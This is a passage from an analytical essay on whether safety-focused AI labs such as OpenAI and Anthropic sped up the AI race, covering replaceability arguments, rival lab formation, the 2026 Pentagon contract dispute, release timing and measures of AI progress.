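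But buyers have little influence when the final prize is large. In the same example with a short race, the prize is worth 100 per round and product revenue only 4, and an unsafe developer can still win the prize after being found out. So whether customers can keep AI companies careful depends partly on what the companies think they are racing for. A lab that wants steady sales to banks and hospitals has good reason to be reliable, but losing customers matters much less to one that expects the first very powerful system to settle who holds power.

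Court-awarded damages can deter ordinary accidents, but they have a similar limit because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. The setback in the online experiment worked like a penalty that took all of the winner's earnings, and raising its maximum chance from 60% to 90% didn't change how people played.

Regulators can act before anything goes wrong, and minimum standards would also make it easier for a careful company to win. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with e = 1, a newcomer that insists on total safety needs a lead of 1 to beat its rival. If a regulator enforced a minimum safety level of 0.7, the rival could gain much less by cutting safety, and a lead of 0.3 would be enough.

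## Without the safety-focused company, would another have taken its place?

An extra competitor tends to make a race less careful. But the founders of safety-focused companies would make a replaceability argument: without their company, a less careful one would have taken its place, leaving the race just as crowded and more dangerous.

### From jobs to companies

MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, applied the idea to career choice. In one example, Sophie takes a job as a charity doctor and saves ten lives a week. If she had turned it down, the charity would have hired another applicant, who might have saved nine, so Sophie's own contribution is one life a week.

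The same subtraction applies to harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company that would otherwise have hired someone less worried about the climate. As long as she causes no more pollution than that person would have, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people who receive her donations are better off.

Founders of AI labs make nearly the same argument, but Sophie fills an existing vacancy, while they created a new company. A charity with one post employs one doctor whoever applies, but no one had set the number of AI labs. MacAskill relies on this difference when he argues that taking a charity job only changes who does it, while a donor's money pays for additional workers. An engineer who joins Anthropic today is like the job applicant, but its founders were more like the donor. Their company displaces another only if the market has room for a limited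 number of companies, as it does in theory under free entry.

MacAskill's real-life example, Oskar Schindler, also fits AI labs awkwardly. Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. He deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than someone else would have, but a lab that needs to be at the frontier to have influence can't be inefficient on purpose.

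Some philosophers object to this reasoning even when the replacement is certain. Bernard Williams imagined George, who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job at a factory that makes them. If George refuses, someone more zealous will take the job. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would betray his deepest commitments. MacAskill grants this for George, but argues that people whose deeper aim is to reduce a harm don't betray that aim by working in the industry that causes the harm.

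MacAskill takes more seriously the risk that such people will gradually adopt their colleagues' values, and suggests protecting themselves with public promises. OpenAI's Charter was such a promise, and Altman's vaguer principles have since replaced it.

### Late and partial replacement

In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the careers charity 80,000 Hours qualified an argument it had helped popularize. It noted that people who fit a job well are probably not especially replaceable, and that anyone who claims replaceability makes a person's impact low needs a much more detailed analysis. Both points apply strongly to the founders of a frontier lab, since few people could do what they did.

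A replacement may also come late or be weaker. If a careful fourth firm joins the earlier race between three firms, and each of the four has a hazard rate of 10% a year, the expected wait is 2.5 years. The table shows how much of the speed-up the careful firm causes.

| If the careful firm had stayed out | Expected wait | How much sooner the discovery comes because of the careful firm |
|---|---|---|
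| An identical firm joins at once | 2.5 years | No sooner |
| An identical firm joins after two years | 2.9 years | 4.5 months |
| A firm half as fast joins after two years | 3.1 years | 7 months |
| Nobody joins | 3.3 years | 10 months |

A two-year delay restores almost half of the full effect on pace. It also reduces the safety benefit, because the careful firm has no reckless firm to displace during those two years.

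Displaced people also go on to do other work. In a thesis on career choice, *Which ethical careers make a difference*, Todd (2012) calls this the Iteration Effect. Each replacement leaves a gap elsewhere that another person may fill, so the effect of a career choice includes the whole chain of replacements. If Anthropic kept a reckless start-up from forming, many of the engineers who would have joined it probably went to Google, Meta or OpenAI and worked on capabilities there.

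### The excuse in experiments

People may use the replacement argument because it is convenient, whether or not it is true. In 2013, Armin Falk and Nora Szech ran an experiment on markets and morals in which participants could earn money by letting a laboratory mouse die. About 46% accepted €10 when they decided alone, compared with about 76% in a market with several traders. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir later repeated the experiment with additional treatments and found that repetition explained the difference, which had seemed to show that markets erode moral values. Traders had made the decision many times, and the difference disappeared when people outside the market did so too.

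Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested whether people act more selfishly when they have the excuse that someone else would otherwise take the same selfish action. A 2017 version of the paper reports that they did so only when no social norm marked the action as immoral. The published version concludes only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse. In another experimental market, however, the excuse eroded moral restraint completely, even though participants agreed with a norm against using it.

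The AI industry has no settled norm against building frontier models. If these results apply to AI, founders would find the argument that another company would have taken their place persuasive whether or not it was true, so their sincere belief in it is weak evidence that it is true.

The mouse experiment also helps show when the argument would be true. Suppose a buyer asks people one at a time, and each has a 46% chance of accepting. The buyer finds a seller 71% of the time with two people to ask, and 95% of the time with five. Replacement can therefore be nearly certain even if most people would refuse, as long as enough people can do the job.

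### Who else was ready to start a lab?

Many people have started AI labs since OpenAI, often after leaving an incumbent.

| Company | Started | Who started it |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 2019 | Former Google researchers |
| Inflection | 2022 | A co-founder of DeepMind, with partners |
| Moonshot | March 2023 | Chinese researchers, including one who had worked at Google and Meta |
| xAI | March 2023 | Elon Musk, with researchers from several leading labs |
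| Mistral | April 2023 | Former DeepMind and Meta researchers |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | The head of a Chinese hedge fund |
| Reflection | 2024 | Former DeepMind researchers |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, with two partners |

Six of these eight companies started after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By then money was easy to raise, and Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within about three months of its founding, without a product. But ChatGPT had persuaded many of the investors, so these companies are poor evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, concluded that nobody else, even in Silicon Valley, put such large sums into scaling up models until ChatGPT appeared. If Hao is right, it might have taken years for another company to take OpenAI's place.

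The better comparisons for Anthropic are Cohere and Inflection, which started within about two years of it. Both had well-known researchers and raised hundreds of millions of dollars, but neither became a leading lab. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024. So other people were willing to start a lab in 2021, but it isn't clear that any of them could have got as far as Anthropic.

Someone who thinks another company would have taken Anthropic's place could argue that Anthropic made this harder for potential competitors by attracting the researchers and money they needed. Amazon, for example, committed $8 billion to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. Without Anthropic, Amazon would probably have spent much of that on another lab or on its own models.

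The company that took Anthropic's place might also have been careful. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with safety as its stated purpose, and without Anthropic, a company of that kind would have had more room and more safety-minded staff to hire. The argument that Anthropic kept out a less careful company assumes that the next entrant would have been less careful, and the existence of many potential entrants doesn't by itself show this.

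By 2026 there were certainly many companies that could train a large model and might have taken the safety-focused company's place, but few could stay at the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, covers ten new designs from January and February alone, all for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of them, with 400 billion parameters, came from Arcee AI, an American start-up that Raschka had not been following. The newsletter Interconnects describes the market for open-weight models as far more crowded than the market for closed ones, where it counts four substantive providers.

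### One team or two?

In 2020, very few people had trained a model as large as GPT-3. Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper, were among those who left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Anthropic's founding therefore split an existing team as much as it added a new one. Critics and defenders interpret this differently.

Critics can argue that such people were so scarce that nobody else could have founded an equivalent company in 2021. The founders may have thought so too. One of the people who left told Hao that the cost of training frontier models would keep rising, so the group was "on a clock" if it wanted to start something. If the opportunity to enter was closing, a later company was less likely to have taken Anthropic's place. Companies did enter later, but at much greater expense and after investors had seen from ChatGPT what the money could buy.

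A defender can point to OpenAI, which lost several leaders of its largest project and still released ChatGPT less than two years later. Other staff evidently knew enough to take over the work, so perhaps some of them could also have founded a rival.

But OpenAI's recovery also supports the critics' argument. As in the earlier race example, a split has the same effect as a new firm once both halves are back at full strength.

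The LessWrong question on splitting a lab, *Is there an analysis of the common consideration*, includes a more careful version of the defence. In this version, if a competing lab is inevitable, a split is good as long as the new lab does more safety work relative to its capabilities work than the lab that would otherwise have appeared. The post makes an exception for the harm of founding the competitor earlier. It also suggests that labs may compete on safety to attract staff or prepare for regulation.

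Some critics object to judging each company only by what would have happened without it. Suppose three labs are racing, and each correctly says that the other two would continue if it stopped. Each can then excuse itself, although the race would end if all three stopped. This method also ignores how one lab's absence could change what the others do. With only two labs, an agreement would be easier to reach and each lab would have more reason to be careful. Defenders of the safety-focused company have to argue that another lab would soon have replaced it.

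The evidence suggests that without Anthropic, another serious lab would probably have appeared by 2023, though later than Anthropic did and perhaps further from the frontier. That puts Anthropic closer to the middle rows of the table in the race example than to the top row.

### How far behind are the followers?

The time followers take to match the leaders is a rough measure of how replaceable the leaders are. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public release.

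Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at 4 months on its index of general capability. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private figure may be more accurate.

Open models used to take longer to catch up. According to SemiAnalysis's *Are open models catching up*, an open model first matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 16 months after its release. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's later GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after its release.

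Removing a company with a three-month lead could slow progress by more than three months, because followers learn from the leader. They read its papers, hire its staff, train on its models' outputs, and know from the start that the approach works. Investors also fund imitations more readily than experiments.

Suppose a leader takes 12 steps a year and a follower trails it by 3 steps, or three months. Each year the follower finds 4 steps itself and copies 8 from the leader. If the leader disappears, the follower slows to 4 steps a year. The leader would have taken its next 12 steps in one year, but the follower needs 15 steps to reach the same point, which takes three years and nine months. Losing the leader therefore causes a delay of two years and nine months, although the follower was only three months behind. The delay would equal the original lag only if the follower had kept pace without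 copying anything.

The open-weight lag can also overstate how much a missing company would delay progress. If one of several leaders disappears, the others are still at the frontier. In November 2026, OpenAI roughly tied Anthropic's best model within days, so removing Anthropic then would have had little immediate effect on the best available capability. The lag is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effect of a missing company. It does show that once a capability exists, nobody can keep it from others for long by declining to sell it.

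### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

The closest thing to a direct test came in early 2026, when Anthropic refused terms from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and its rivals could take the business. Anthropic had signed a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, and Claude was the only AI model on the department's most sensitive classified systems.

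The Department of War wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but promised to help the department move smoothly to another supplier if it wanted to. An official had already admitted that rivals were "just behind" in specialized government applications and that Claude would be hard to replace quickly, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

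Two possible replacements reached agreements with the Pentagon within days of Amodei's statement. By 23 February, three days before the statement, xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, as Axios reported in *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Officials considered xAI's model, Grok, less advanced and less reliable than Claude, according to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*. OpenAI reached its own agreement on 27 February, the day after the statement.

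OpenAI's terms were stricter than xAI's. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two prohibitions as Anthropic and adds a third on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI argues that its agreement has more safeguards than Anthropic's earlier one. The models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI controls the safety systems and its cleared staff are involved. OpenAI also asked the department to offer the same terms to every lab.

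But the contract language that OpenAI published allows "all lawful purposes" and ties the limits mostly to existing law and policy. It bars AI from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI argues more persuasively that fully autonomous weapons would need models running on the device itself, which the agreement doesn't cover.

On surveillance, Amodei had objected that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing, which AI could combine into a picture of anyone's life. OpenAI's first version did not mention purchased data. An amendment on 2 March prohibited deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal information. OpenAI, the replacement, therefore ended up with written terms that were close to Anthropic's position on surveillance but looser on weapons.

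Breaking Defense reported in *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) that the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks on 1 May. They included Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (which by then owned xAI) and the start-up Reflection. According to DW, the stated purpose was "lawful operational use". Outsiders can't compare the terms in detail, and Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails.

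Moving the work took much longer than signing the contracts. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said about 90% of classified work had moved by 10 September (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026). Full replacement therefore took about seven months.

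Michael said that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Palantir had included Claude in its military software, and its technology chief said that the change had not hampered operations, as Belfiore (2026) reported in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Both men have an interest in making these claims, but the department did find other suppliers.

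The rivals could step in quickly because they had already trained their own models and the department kept using Claude while it switched. Neither condition would have held in 2021 if Anthropic had not been founded. The episode is good evidence that one lab can't keep an existing capability from a determined buyer, but much weaker evidence that another group would have started a similar lab if Anthropic's founders had not.

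The department responded to Anthropic's refusal by designating it a supply chain risk, which the company says has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A federal judge struck down one version of the designation in August, but an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October a bipartisan group of former officials asked the appeals court to reconsider, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*.

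## Did OpenAI and Anthropic make their rivals move faster?

Anthropic's rivals could take over its Pentagon work because they had already trained strong models. They may have trained those models sooner because Anthropic existed, and Google may earlier have sped up because of OpenAI. Insiders have described some of these reactions in detail, but the only evidence for others is the order of events.

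### Google and OpenAI before ChatGPT

OpenAI's clearest early effect was on researchers' pay. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI announced itself, Altman emailed Musk that DeepMind was about to give OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers". He suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The email is now in the court record of Musk's lawsuit. Altman was passing on a rumor, but pay at OpenAI was certainly high. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn 2023) reports from tax records that Sutskever, who came from Google, earned $1.9 million a year in his first few years at OpenAI.

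It is much harder to find anything that Google built sooner because OpenAI was founded. Two plausible candidates predate the founding. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat a professional player in October 2015, and Google gave away its TensorFlow software for building AI that November.

A better candidate is BERT, a language model that Google published in October 2018, four months after OpenAI published a similar model, GPT. Both learned from a large body of ordinary text before their developers tuned them for particular tasks. Google's researchers clearly had OpenAI in mind, because they made one version of BERT the same size as GPT so that people could compare them. But GPT used the transformer, a design that Google had published in 2017, and other groups had already shown that this kind of training worked. Google would probably have built something like BERT fairly soon anyway.

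GPT-3 appeared in May 2020. DeepMind did not publish a larger model of the same general kind until December 2021, and Google did not until April 2022. Google already had a chatbot, Meena, four months before GPT-3. If GPT-3 alarmed Google's managers, the company's publications did not show it for a long time.

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI probably did more to speed up Microsoft. According to Kahn, people saw Microsoft as trailing in AI, and it had tried and failed to hire a famous AI scientist while building an expensive cluster of chips. Its $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 gave it advanced models to run on such machines, and by January 2023 it had committed a total of about $13 billion. A newcomer can therefore speed up a race by helping a rich company that has fallen behind to catch up. The race models leave this out because the firms in them don't form partnerships. Microsoft would have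 spent heavily on AI without OpenAI, but it probably would have achieved less.

### How an unreleased Claude hurried ChatGPT

When Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, OpenAI was working on two similar projects. According to a Reuters story from June 2026, which Inside Retail reprinted, some OpenAI employees were building a "super-assistant", while the co-founder John Schulman worked separately on a chat interface. At one point, officials considered launching the assistant in March 2023 alongside GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumors of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to build one as fast as they could. One person recalled suddenly having to "ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

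The Reuters story relies on four unnamed people. In a November 2023 Atlantic article, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel had already connected the launch to rumors about Anthropic. In *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, a short note on their article, Willison (2023) took the article as strong support for the theory that OpenAI was deeply divided over speed and caution. The Reuters and Atlantic reports may share some sources, so they don't count as fully independent confirmation.

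Brockman gave Kahn a different account two months after the launch. He said test users hadn't known what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the right data. It released the general chatbot almost as a last resort, and Brockman doubted it would work. Kahn notes that OpenAI was raising money at the time, which a cynic might think explains the date. OpenAI called the timing a coincidence.

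These accounts are compatible. Brockman explains why OpenAI had a working chatbot it wasn't using, and the rumors explain why the company released it in late November. An executive speaking to the press after a great success also had little reason to credit a rival.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched its chatbot that day, Anthropic brought ChatGPT's launch forward by three and a half months. But officials had only considered a March launch, and it might have slipped. Another company might also have started the boom before OpenAI. Character.AI, founded by former Google researchers, had opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022, though it attracted far less attention than ChatGPT.

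OpenAI might have reacted similarly to a different rival. A former employee told Kahn that OpenAI had limited access to its image generator DALL-E 2 for fear of misuse, then quickly reversed that decision when Midjourney and Stability AI launched competing products. OpenAI says it opened access only after careful testing. If the former employee is right, OpenAI also responded to rivals that were less close to it than Anthropic was.

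An earlier launch also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, so the November rumors can't have sped up its training. They could have affected the pace of progress only through the effects of ChatGPT's launch, mainly investment and other companies' reactions.

Suppose the boom made progress g times as fast as before and began m months earlier because of Anthropic. During those m months, the field made m(g − 1) extra months of progress, measured at the old speed. At the new speed, that much progress takes m(g − 1)/g months, so every later milestone arrives that much sooner. If m is 3.5, later milestones arrived 1.75 months sooner if the boom doubled the speed of progress, and about five weeks sooner if it raised the speed by half. However strong the boom, the gain can't exceed 3.5 months, provided that a launch in March would have set off a boom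 of the same size.

Holding Claude back probably led to a slower race than releasing it in the summer of 2022, which might have started the boom several months before ChatGPT. But the pace might have been slower still if Anthropic hadn't built a chatbot. As in the cable study, the incumbent responded to a rival that hadn't yet started selling anything, so keeping a product off the market doesn't prevent a race if competitors find out that it exists.

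### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA, but had been reluctant to release it because misuse might damage the company's reputation. Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google reportedly declared a "code red". Kahn, citing the New York Times, writes that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, held meetings to redefine the company's AI strategy. Google planned to release 20 new AI products in 2023, demonstrate a chat version of its search engine, and "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

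Google announced its Bard chatbot in February 2023. In April it announced a merger of its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, and in December it released its first Gemini models. Bard mostly shows that Google was releasing sooner, since it initially ran on a version of LaMDA, which Google had already built. The merger and Gemini are better evidence that Google was also developing faster, because they brought researchers and chips together for one large project. Google might have merged the labs eventually, but ChatGPT made the need much more urgent.

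Google's response to ChatGPT is the strongest case of an incumbent reacting to a safety-focused entrant, and its timing fits the studies of other industries. Google reacted far more visibly to ChatGPT's popularity in 2022 than to OpenAI's founding in 2015. Its plan to accept more risk suggests that the pressure made it less careful as well as faster.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, Amodei said that Anthropic "didn't cause the big acceleration" of the previous winter. He thought Google's reaction might be ten times more important than anything else. Amodei was right that OpenAI launched the product and Google chose how to respond. But if the reporting on OpenAI is accurate, Anthropic unintentionally influenced the timing of both.

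An anonymous forum post, *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, had argued that the release would accelerate an AI arms race between Google and Microsoft. But by the time Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4, Google had already announced Bard and Microsoft had added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Claude's release had no obvious effect on either company, and Anthropic seems to have hurried its rivals more while it was holding the chatbot back.

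### From near the frontier to the front

For its first few years, Anthropic gave many people the impression that it would stay slightly behind the leaders. In a 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Amodei said that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or training models much bigger than other companies did, but that its safety research needed models "reasonably close to state of the art". In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that the largest version, Opus, beat its competitors on most of the common tests.

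Critics thought that Anthropic had broken its word. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had understood from Amodei that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier. An Anthropic employee replied that he had never had that impression, even before joining. He understood the strategy as thinking carefully about each release and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research. Nobody produced a written promise, and Anthropic's fundraising presentation, which leaked in 2023, had suggested that the company did intend to advance the frontier. In it, Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

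Anthropic could have reconciled these statements by training the best model but selling only the second best, which would have limited the pressure its products put on rivals. But the rumors of November 2022 had already shown that a rival could react to a model that was not for sale.

Claude 3 came out a year after GPT-4 and did only slightly better on most tests, and OpenAI's newer versions of GPT-4 beat it on some of them. Its defenders argued that a release like this does little to speed up the race. If OpenAI launched its next model three months earlier in response, it would be more likely to save the time by cutting safety testing or user trials than by shortening training, since the new model had to be better than Claude 3. OpenAI could also learn something by studying Claude 3, but it had trained GPT-4 much earlier and probably already knew most of the methods.

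Later events fit this argument fairly well. OpenAI released GPT-4o ten weeks after Claude 3, and The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet its launch date. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 for another 15 months. Even the hurry over GPT-4o may have had little to do with Anthropic, because OpenAI presented the model one day before Google's annual developer conference.

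Each company has since changed its work in response to the other. According to the Reuters story, Amodei saw OpenAI's early success with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and moved researchers onto them around late 2024. In late 2025 Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its programming tool, and OpenAI responded by putting more resources into its own, Codex. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI testing company Arena, told Reuters that whenever either company releases something, people bet that the other will soon follow.

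When a company releases a model days after a rival does, the model must already have been nearly ready, so the timing is weak evidence that the rival sped up development. Moving researchers to another project is better evidence that a rival changed what the company does. Even then, the company may only have changed direction, not sped up, because the researchers who moved to Codex would otherwise have worked on something else.

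By July 2026, Anthropic's models ranked at the top of most independent tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic was no longer staying behind its rivals, whatever it had meant to promise in its early years.

### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, when he worked on training models to use computers. He later led an internal research infrastructure team, and he resigned in the late summer of 2026. In November he explained that he had left partly because he had come to doubt that Anthropic's existence made the world better. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, argues that Anthropic significantly accelerated the race in three ways:

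- It pushed the frontier itself.
- It helped Chinese companies advance through distillation, which means training one model on another model's outputs.
- It added to the pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors.

Zarkesh believes Anthropic's founders were sincere, and thinks their sincerity is part of the problem. People who trust their own company more than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. They then find it hard to make any decision that might cause the company to fall behind, and easy to justify compromises that keep it in front. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement as desirable.

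He gives two examples of safety policies that Anthropic dropped because of competition. Anthropic had decided to stop offering zero data retention, under which it doesn't keep business customers' data, but reversed that decision. It also removed a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions.

In the letter, Zarkesh also praises Anthropic's published safety research, its work with politicians and its recent sacrifices, including a delay to its next large training run and the transfer of many capabilities researchers to safety work. He worries about the acceleration, but he worries more that Anthropic's hostile view of its competitors and of China has made cooperation harder. He thinks the two problems are connected, because Anthropic would find it harder to justify its own speed if it trusted OpenAI more.

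Zarkesh saw the test of this in OpenAI's decision in November 2026 to publish its record of pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text before its later training. He calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that competitors would reciprocate. He admits that loss is only a rough guide to danger, and that OpenAI may have proposed a measure that suits it.

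Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*. Amodei's November essay answers part of the letter, though it isn't a reply and appeared just before most people saw the letter. Alongside the concession about acceleration, Amodei maintains that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Days later Anthropic published its own loss curve and warned that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, according to Wissner-Gross (2026), in *Welcome to December 6, 2026*. Zarkesh had feared Anthropic would find this kind of reciprocity difficult.

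Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 for reasons similar to Zarkesh's and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) adds that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support of Coxon.

### How well the charges hold up

Anthropic clearly pushed the frontier in 2026, but its lead was short. According to Wissner-Gross, one outsider who compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves put Anthropic about two months ahead. On broader tests, the two companies were roughly level in November. Without Anthropic's own models, the best available model would therefore have been at most a few months behind. This estimate leaves out any effect Anthropic had on how hard its rivals worked, which is the subject of Zarkesh's third charge.

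Much of the evidence on distillation comes from Anthropic itself. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of creating more than 24,000 fake accounts to distill Claude, according to *Anthropic's Two-Front War* (2026). But Anthropic was trying to prevent this copying, and the Chinese companies had other models to copy. A year earlier, OpenAI had said it had evidence that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models. Without Claude, these companies would have lost only what they could learn better from Claude than from its competitors. That may have been substantial for programming, where Claude was especially strong.

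The charge about self-improvement is the most serious and the hardest to check. Claude Code's success did lead OpenAI to put more resources into AI that writes software, and such AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter by June 2026 as they had on average from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But Anthropic's rivals had already started similar work. OpenAI made its first Codex model in 2021, before Anthropic had any product. In May 2025, Google described a system that had found ways to speed up the training of Gemini. In October 2025, before the Claude Code update that Reuters describes, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic didn't give its rivals the idea, but it probably made this work more urgent for them.

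Zarkesh was well placed to see how Anthropic made decisions, but not how Google and OpenAI did. He has since had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs and people in AI safety, which may have filled some of the gap. He doesn't estimate the size of any of the three effects in months.

All of these effects would be small if AI companies race because they want to. Holden Karnofsky told Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that too many of them really do, and that it is wrong to see them as wanting to slow down but feeling forced to race. If he is right, one company's departure wouldn't slow the others much. Karnofsky works at Anthropic, so he has an interest in this conclusion, and some of his evidence is out of date. In September 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.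 Companies whose leaders think this way may respond to what a competitor does, for better or worse.

### What the trends can show

If either company had a large effect on the pace, measures of AI progress might bend soon after it entered. Several have bent upward since 2010:

| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train notable models | Doubled about every 20 months before 2010 | Doubled about every 6 months afterwards |
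| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | About 8 points a year before April 2024 | About 15 points a year afterwards |
| Length of software task that AI can complete | Doubled about every 7 months | Doubled about every 4 months by mid-2026 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Fell slowly from 2022 through 2025 | Fell about seven times faster from early 2026 |

The figures for computing power come from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), which also found that companies began training a new class of much larger models in late 2015, when OpenAI launched. But the early examples included DeepMind's AlphaGo, which was already playing professionals before the launch. The two events probably had a common cause, since DeepMind's progress had worried OpenAI's founders.

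Epoch AI found in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown by four to five times a year since 2010. There was no jump after Anthropic's founding in 2021 or ChatGPT's launch in 2022. This steady growth doesn't rule out a large effect, because the cost of training the biggest models was more than doubling every year and investors had to put in ever larger sums to sustain the trend. Investors did so because of ChatGPT. Without it, growth might have slowed, but the data can't show whether it would have.

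By 2026 computing power had also become a poor guide to who was ahead. According to Wissner-Gross, most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, which is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. At the old growth rate, training compute would have increased 64 to 125 times in those three years. Anthropic must have become a leading developer largely by other means, such as better methods and training data.

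The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has too little data from before 2023 to test the effect of either company's founding, but it covers the period when Anthropic caught up. A December 2025 analysis by Epoch AI found that progress on the index sped up in about April 2024, one month after Anthropic released Claude 3. This timing is weak evidence that Claude 3 caused the acceleration, because the model barely improved on GPT-4. Epoch AI linked the change to the rise of reasoning models, and OpenAI released the first prominent one in September 2024.

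The third row in the table comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *跑得最快的人却喊着要刹车？* (四月, 2026), a Chinese article on Anthropic's report about self-improvement, gives the figures for three Claude models. Claude 3 Opus could handle tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024, roughly the same as GPT-4 a year earlier. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours about a year later.

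Between the first two of those models, the time horizon doubled about every 2.7 months, much faster than the industry's trend. But Anthropic was catching up that year, partly by adopting the reasoning methods that OpenAI had shown to work, so a good deal of its fastest progress was due to OpenAI. From Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6, the doubling time was about four months, the same as the industry's newer trend.

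Progress sped up further in 2026. METR calculated the change in OpenAI's pretraining loss in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026). In his September essay, Amodei says progress accelerated drastically around that summer, mainly because AI across the industry was getting better at building the next generation of AI. This explanation competes with the idea that Anthropic caused the acceleration, but doesn't rule it out. If Zarkesh is right, Anthropic is one reason the industry put so much effort into automating AI research.

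Even a real effect could be too small to find in these data. Suppose Anthropic's rumored chatbot brought later milestones forward by 1.75 months. At the old rate of doubling every seven months, time horizons at any given date would have been about 19% longer as a result. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon in 2025 at 2 hours and 17 minutes, with an uncertainty range of about 1 hour to almost 4.5 hours.

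## Did rivals adopt the newcomers' safety practices?

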